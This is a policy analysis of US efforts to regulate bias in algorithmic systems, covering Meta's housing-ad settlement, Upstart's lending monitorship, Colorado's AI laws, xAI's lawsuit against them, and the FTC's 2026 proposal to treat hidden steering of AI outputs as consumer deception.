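Some misses are due to chance. If half of an eligible audience are women and an advertisement appears 300 times to randomly chosen users, there is about an 8% chance that women's share of those appearances will differ from 50% by more than 5 percentage points. With 1,000 appearances, the chance is well under 1%. This helps explain why the targets are lower for the group that includes smaller advertisements.

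The results also don't show how much the system helped, because some advertisements would have matched their eligible audience without it. They are based on how many times an advertisement was shown, so showing it five times to one woman counts the same as showing it once to each of five women.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, recalculated Meta's results from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same figures, so this was more a check of Meta's arithmetic than an independent measurement. Guidehouse had no access to data on individual users, so it tested the method on invented data and confirmed that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off for race.

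### Who set the target, who measured it and who paid

| | Upstart | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Monitor proposed a limit on lost accuracy; Upstart refused it | Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numbers |
| Measurement | Monitor, using Upstart's data and paid by Upstart | Meta, with Guidehouse checking the calculations |
| Likely cost of a smaller gap | Lower expected profit for lenders and investors | Higher advertising costs or fewer clicks |
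| If the company failed to comply | Advocacy groups could end the agreement and sue | Court could enforce the settlement |

Relman Colfax had deeper access than Guidehouse and could build and test new models, but it could not make Upstart use one. Guidehouse had a narrower job but an enforceable standard. Meta's negotiations were also easier in one respect, because its target did not require anyone to lend to a borrower who might default. Unless Meta absorbs the difference, advertisers probably bear most of the cost, since the system directs their budgets towards people whom Meta considers less likely to respond.

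Meta's target, like LinkedIn's re-ranking, takes the makeup of the starting pool as given. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white suburb, the target will be a mostly white audience.

The settlement provided for court oversight through June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the court extended that oversight, Meta no longer has a court-enforced duty to run the system or meet its targets, but the Fair Housing Act still applies.

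By then, an executive order of April 2025 had told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order matters most for an arrangement like Meta's, which depended on the Justice Department being willing to bring a case and monitor the result. A similar case could still rest partly on intentional discrimination, because the department had alleged that Meta's algorithms used protected traits. The Supreme Court also confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and no agency can undo that ruling by itself.

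The change did not directly affect Upstart's monitorship, because that was a private contract that had already ended. But the threat of legal action had given Upstart a reason to sign the contract, and that threat is weaker for personal loans than for housing. The Supreme Court ruling does not cover the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which the legal support for disparate-impact claims comes from federal regulations and lower-court decisions.

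The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal on "suppression of accuracy" could also discourage lenders from adopting something like Model 2. Consumer Finance Monitor advises lenders to consider whether the commission might object to their bias testing and adjustments. Under the proposal, a lender that followed Relman Colfax's recommendation and accepted a few points of extra error to narrow a racial gap might have to explain that choice prominently to its customers.

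## The US dispute over whether bias safeguards make AI outputs deceptive

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating some bias safeguards as consumer deception under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It argues that a company probably breaks this law if it markets an AI system as accurate but secretly designs it to pursue another aim, and that a state law requiring that design is no defence. Its main example of such a state law comes from Colorado.

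### Colorado's first law and the response from Washington

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, education, health care and similar matters. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disfavour a person or group. Because the definition included impact, it could cover unequal results that nobody intended. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $20,000.

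The definition of algorithmic discrimination in Colorado's 2024 AI Act made an exception for AI used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but stated reservations about it, and the legislature later delayed its start to June 30, 2026.

The White House started with the government's own purchases. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", issued on July 23, 2025, told agencies to buy language models that are factually truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office later issued guidance on applying those principles to contracts. The federal government is a very large customer, but a developer that doesn't want its business can ignore the order.

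Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, criticised Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law by name. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act applies when a state requires changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". It also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

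### xAI's suit

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists four claims: that the law compels speech, regulates business outside Colorado, is too vague, and denies people equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. It argued that the law both compelled and authorised discrimination based on race, sex, religion and other traits.

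The exception for diversity supports the claim that the law authorised some discrimination. An employer could have defended a preference for one group by saying it was meant to increase diversity, but could not have defended the opposite preference that way. The claim that the law compelled discrimination is harder to establish. It depends on developers being able to prevent unequal results only by taking group membership into account. But the definition covered only *unlawful* impact, and US law generally permits unequal results that have a sufficient business justification, so unequal results alone would not have been a violation.

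xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) goes further and alleges that the law would make developers produce "progressive ideology instead of the truth". That fear fits political conversation better than it fits the law. By the complaint's own account, the law applied to outputs that someone uses as a basis for a consequential decision. It could have covered Grok when a personnel department used it to screen résumés, one of the uses xAI mentions, but not ordinarily when a student asked it about crime rates.

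### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado replaced SB 24-205 with SB 26-189 before the earlier law took effect. The state House passed the new bill 57 to 6 on May 9, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), and it became law five days later. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The new law deals mainly with what businesses must tell people and how people can challenge a decision. It covers systems that process personal data and "materially influence" a consequential decision. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a business must give notice that it uses such a system. If someone is turned down or offered much worse terms, the business must explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can correct false personal data, such as a wrong employment date, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

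Colorado's AI law addresses discrimination through the state's anti-discrimination laws. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, developers and the businesses that use their systems share liability in proportion to fault. A developer is liable only if the business used the system as intended and the system materially influenced the decision. For example, a developer that a court found 30% at fault for a $100,000 loss would owe $30,000.

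In a footnote to its proposal, the Commission acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law but says that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed the regulations at the centre of the dispute. The Commission's objection is weaker against the new version, because the pressure on developers now comes largely from anti-discrimination rules that also apply to employers who use no AI.

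### The Commission's argument

The Commission approved the proposal by 2 votes to 0 and invited comments until July 31. The argument has six steps:

1. *Companies promise accuracy.* The proposal cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It also finds an implied promise in the way companies sell AI as a tool for solving problems. Consumers, it argues, expect the best answer the technology allows.
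2. *Users rely on that promise.* They ask AI systems about health, money and relationships, and seldom check the answers.
3. *Hidden steering breaks the promise.* Output steering is the Commission's term for designing a system to pursue aims other than those its users expect. The proposal's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what it believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.
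4. *That is deceptive.* Since 1984 the Commission has asked whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The developer's motive makes no difference.
5. *State law is no excuse.* The FTC (2026) contends that a state law is "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it, to the extent that the two conflict.
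6. *Disclosure may cure the fault.* A company can pursue other aims if it says so clearly and prominently. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough.

Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that wrong answers caused by technical limits do not by themselves break the law, and that blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks raises no concern. A company could still get into trouble by overstating how rarely its system makes mistakes.

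Suppose two chatbots both say that half of US chief executives are women, one because it learned from poor data and the other because its developer trained it to suggest parity. Under the Commission's theory, only the second developer has deceived anyone, although users of both chatbots received the same false answer. Investigators would probably need internal documents or testimony to tell the two cases apart.

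The evidence for the second step is thin. The law firm Steptoe quotes the proposal as stating that consumers accept outputs without further checking "over 90% of the time". PPC Land traces the figure to a Forbes column about Anthropic's research and describes it as the share of users who don't check. These are different quantities. If every user checked 8 out of 100 answers, 92% of answers would go unchecked even though every user checked some. Many answers, such as a birthday poem, also need no checking. And if the research covered only what people typed to the chatbot, it would have missed anyone who looked up the answer elsewhere.

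The argument doesn't depend on the figure being right, because a company that advertises accuracy should provide it even to customers who check. The argument's first step, inferring a promise from the company's marketing, matters more. "Truth-seeking" is a fairly specific promise about factual answers. Selling a general problem-solving tool is much weaker evidence that a company has promised to put accuracy before every other aim.

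### If disclosure is a cure, what is left to preempt?

The fifth and sixth steps are in tension. Federal law can override a state law by implication when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. But if prominent disclosure removes the deception, a company can usually obey both laws by making the change Colorado wants and telling its customers. Steptoe identifies this as a way to comply.

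Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the Commission as saying that a law requiring a company "to deceive its consumers" obviously conflicts with Section 5. Such a law would, but Colorado's first law didn't require secrecy. According to xAI's complaint, it required developers to tell the public how they evaluated and reduced algorithmic discrimination. xAI objected to these disclosures as a burden, though the Commission now offers disclosure as the remedy. The Commission might not consider a page on a developer's website prominent enough, but the requirement didn't stop companies from saying more.

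The strongest case for preemption is that developers might hide changes made to comply with state law, because a hiring tool labeled "less accurate, to comply with Colorado law" would be hard to sell. Hiding the change would still be the company's choice, and a court would have to decide whether the incentive to do so amounts to a conflict with federal law. The proposed policy statement can't settle the question, because a policy statement doesn't override state law by itself. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes such statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

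The label could also mislead employers by stating that the tool puts other aims ahead of accuracy when a safeguard has made it more accurate.

### Objections from the comments

Groups with very different politics commented on the proposal, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), and the free-market R Street Institute, in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, supported the basic concern. It argued in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as more people get their information from them.

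In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, an essay on the technology site Techdirt, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the Commission's proposal doesn't identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". According to BCLP, all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical. The Commission can reply that it need only show that a claim is *likely* to mislead reasonable customers. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, accepts this standard even though it opposes the proposal.

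Even so, someone has to establish what customers expect. When the Commission acted against DoNotPay over claims that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, an investigator could compare those claims with the product. An implied promise has no wording to compare, but the Commission could survey users. It might ask one group what they think determines the sex of the doctor in a generated picture, then tell another group about prompt rewriting and ask whether they would choose a different product. The answers would help show whether people are misled and whether it matters to them, which are two parts of the Commission's own standard.

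In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argue that the FTC's AI policy proposal violates the First Amendment and exceeds the agency's powers (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier*, 2026). Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of EFF write in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The ACLU (2026) adds that people use AI to create art, satire and commentary on public affairs.

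The best reply is that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The Commission would leave developers free to build a model with any outlook they like, provided they don't sell it as something else. This argument works well against a company that advertises a neutral source of facts and secretly slants its answers, but less well if the promise is only implied. If selling a chatbot counts as promising accuracy, officials have to decide which answers are accurate before they can say whether the company kept its promise. On contested subjects, that comes close to judging the speech itself.

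Opponents of Colorado's law and opponents of the Commission's proposal both cite the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. xAI quotes it against Colorado on the danger of letting a government change private speech to suit its own ideals, and Fentonmiller cites it against the Commission. If Grok's answers are xAI's protected speech, that protection applies whether Colorado is seeking less disparity or the federal government is seeking more accuracy. The Commission's position is stronger than Colorado's to the extent that it regulates only advertising, but weaker to the extent that it infers advertising claims from the product itself.

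The joint comment also objects to "jawboning", or informal government pressure on speech. All the leading chatbots are trained to be more helpful and less harmful, and PPC Land notes that the proposal doesn't define where this training ends and ideological steering begins. A cautious company might drop a lawful safeguard to avoid an investigation. The Commission's defenders can answer that the boundary would become clearer case by case, as it has for other kinds of advertising, and that companies would have even less guidance if the Commission said nothing.

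TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, published a more sympathetic criticism. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) argues that the Commission has identified a "genuine consumer protection concern". He thinks consumers who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues "objectives materially different from the ones consumers reasonably expect". He considers several parts of the proposal sound but thinks others depart significantly from the Commission's usual framework.

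The proposal could be limited to explicit promises and factual questions. The main objection is that companies could then avoid the rule by advertising vaguely while still benefiting from users' trust. But that risk already exists for other products, and the Commission's ordinary test covers implied claims when there is evidence that customers inferred them.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the Commission to withdraw the proposal. An important civil rights argument against the proposal is that testing for bias often makes a system more accurate, so it is a mistake to treat fairness and accuracy as conflicting goals.

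Some evidence suggests that reducing bias need not make a model less accurate. LinkedIn found that one of its models underestimated women and that correcting the scores would improve its predictions. Leino and colleagues reduced bias in classifiers by removing weak features, with no loss of accuracy. In such cases the Federal Trade Commission should have no objection, because the safeguard serves the aim users expect.

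The strongest reply is that correcting bias doesn't always improve accuracy. Both of the fairer models described by Upstart's monitor had higher prediction errors than the one the company was using. In the COMPAS dispute, equalising error rates would have required different cut-offs for people with the same predicted risk. The civil rights argument is therefore a stronger case for bias testing than for every correction that might follow. A company has to test before it can know whether a correction improves or reduces accuracy, so a rule that discouraged testing would also make disclosures less reliable.

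### A statistic, a doctor and a hiring score

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the Commission misunderstands both how developers build AI and what "accurate" means. xAI's own complaint supports the first point, since it describes how developers choose which data to include and how a language model begins by learning to predict the next piece of text. Much of what people write is false, so learning to predict text does not make a model truthful, and there is no original, truthful model for a state law to distort.

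The second point depends on the request.

| Request | What would make the output accurate | Hidden change that best fits the Commission's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US chief executives who are women | The published figure, 31% in 2023 | Answering 50% to suggest parity |
| A picture of a doctor | Nothing for one picture; for many, a match with a chosen reference population | Advertising pictures that match the workforce, then aiming for equal shares |
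| A hiring score | A correct prediction of job performance, if employers measure it fairly | Choosing a less predictive model to narrow a gap, without telling the employer |

The Commission's case is strongest for a request for a national statistic, because a developer that secretly replaced the real figure would mislead nearly everyone who asked. But someone asking for a national figure is usually not deciding whether to hire or lend, so Colorado's laws would rarely cover the request, which makes it a poor example of what they required.

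It is harder to judge whether an answer is deceptive when its figures are correct. OpenAI's sample SAT answer adds a sentence about the causes of the average scores, which a critic could call undisclosed steering and a defender could call context. It is clear what it means for the averages to be accurate, but people dispute what it means for a short account of their causes to be accurate.

A deliberate, undisclosed change to an image generator can make its pictures of doctors match the actual workforce more closely or less closely. In Choi and colleagues' critical care test, women made up 9.3% of the physicians in Midjourney's images, compared with 27.3% of practising physicians, a gap of 18 percentage points. If Midjourney's developer secretly raised the share to 35%, the gap would shrink to about 8 points, but raising it to 50% would widen the gap to about 23.

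Under the exemption for honest error, a developer that leaves the 9.3% alone can blame the technology, while one that intervenes has made a design choice that it may need to disclose. A developer might reasonably conclude that it is safest to leave a known skew alone. The Commission could avoid this by asking whether the change moved the output away from what users expect. That question is easier to answer for historical prompts, since people who asked Gemini for a German soldier of 1943 had good reason to expect a plausible one.

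The hiring score has a clearer meaning because the applicants are real and some will do the job better than others. Suppose an employer buys a tool to find the best candidates, and the developer secretly substitutes a less predictive model to narrow a gap between groups. The employer didn't get what it paid for. The argument for disclosure is strong, and telling one business customer is much easier than notifying millions of chatbot users.

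But an employer also expects a tool it can lawfully use. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act restricts hiring practices that have an unjustified disparate impact. Since 1991 it has also prohibited adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. A developer that looks for a less discriminatory alternative, as Upstart's monitor did for loans, may be helping its customer comply with federal law, which the Commission can't treat as preempted.

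The records used to check a hiring score may also be wrong. In a hypothetical group of 100 women and 100 men, 50 of each are good workers, but managers recognise all 50 good men and only 40 of the good women. If the managers' ratings serve as the records, a model that reproduces them scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 95% because it misjudges 10 women. A model that correctly identifies all 100 good workers scores only 95% against the same records.

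Correcting for the managers' mistakes would make the tool more accurate. Yet a critic could describe the correction in the Commission's own terms, as a developer changing the output because it believes there are "historical injustices" in the facts. Evidence that the records are wrong distinguishes a legitimate correction from a distortion. A developer could provide that evidence with a separate measure of performance, such as sales or error rates, but not by simply assuming that women were underrated by 10 people in every 50.

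### Where matters stood in December 2026

The Commission's statement still appears to be a proposal. Even if the Commission adopts it, courts could still reject its reading of Section 5. They have not yet ruled on the preemption theory.

xAI's response to Colorado was to sue, and its complaint shares much of the Commission's reasoning. The comments discussed above came from advocacy groups, think tanks and an individual lawyer, so they don't show how the developers named in the proposal would comply. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution already disclose a good deal, but most users never see them, so they may not meet the Commission's standard of prominence.

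The theory could also apply to xAI. If it is deceptive for a company to steer a model in ways that contradict its promise of accuracy, the political direction of the steering shouldn't matter. xAI published its July 2025 instruction that Grok should assume media viewpoints were biased, but someone using Grok on X would not necessarily have known about it.

xAI's case was still pending in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The state had agreed in April to suspend enforcement. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) sets out the schedule:

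1. Colorado adopts final rules for the law.
2. xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order blocking enforcement while the case continues.
3. The court rules on that request.
4. The attorney general can pursue only violations that occur more than 14 days after the ruling.

The order covers SB 26-189 as well as the law it replaced, and it isn't limited to violations by xAI. If Colorado adopted its rules on December 15, for example, xAI would have until January 12, when the law would already be in effect. If the court then ruled on March 1, the attorney general could never enforce the law against violations that occurred before March 16.

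The rules were still in draft in the autumn. Weiser's office proposed a first version in August and a revised one on October 6, then held a hearing on October 26. One of the main questions was how much a system must contribute to a decision before it "materially influences" the result. 葉 reports that the office had asked for views on a low threshold and a high one. The choice could determine whether the law covers a score that a recruiter glances at but doesn't follow.

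Business groups wanted more time and a narrower law. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw said this offer would not bind the office later. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

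The Chamber did not expect the final version until shortly before January 1. Businesses therefore have to prepare notices and human reviews for a law that the state has promised not to enforce yet. Meanwhile, the Commission is considering whether some of their system changes would need a warning label.
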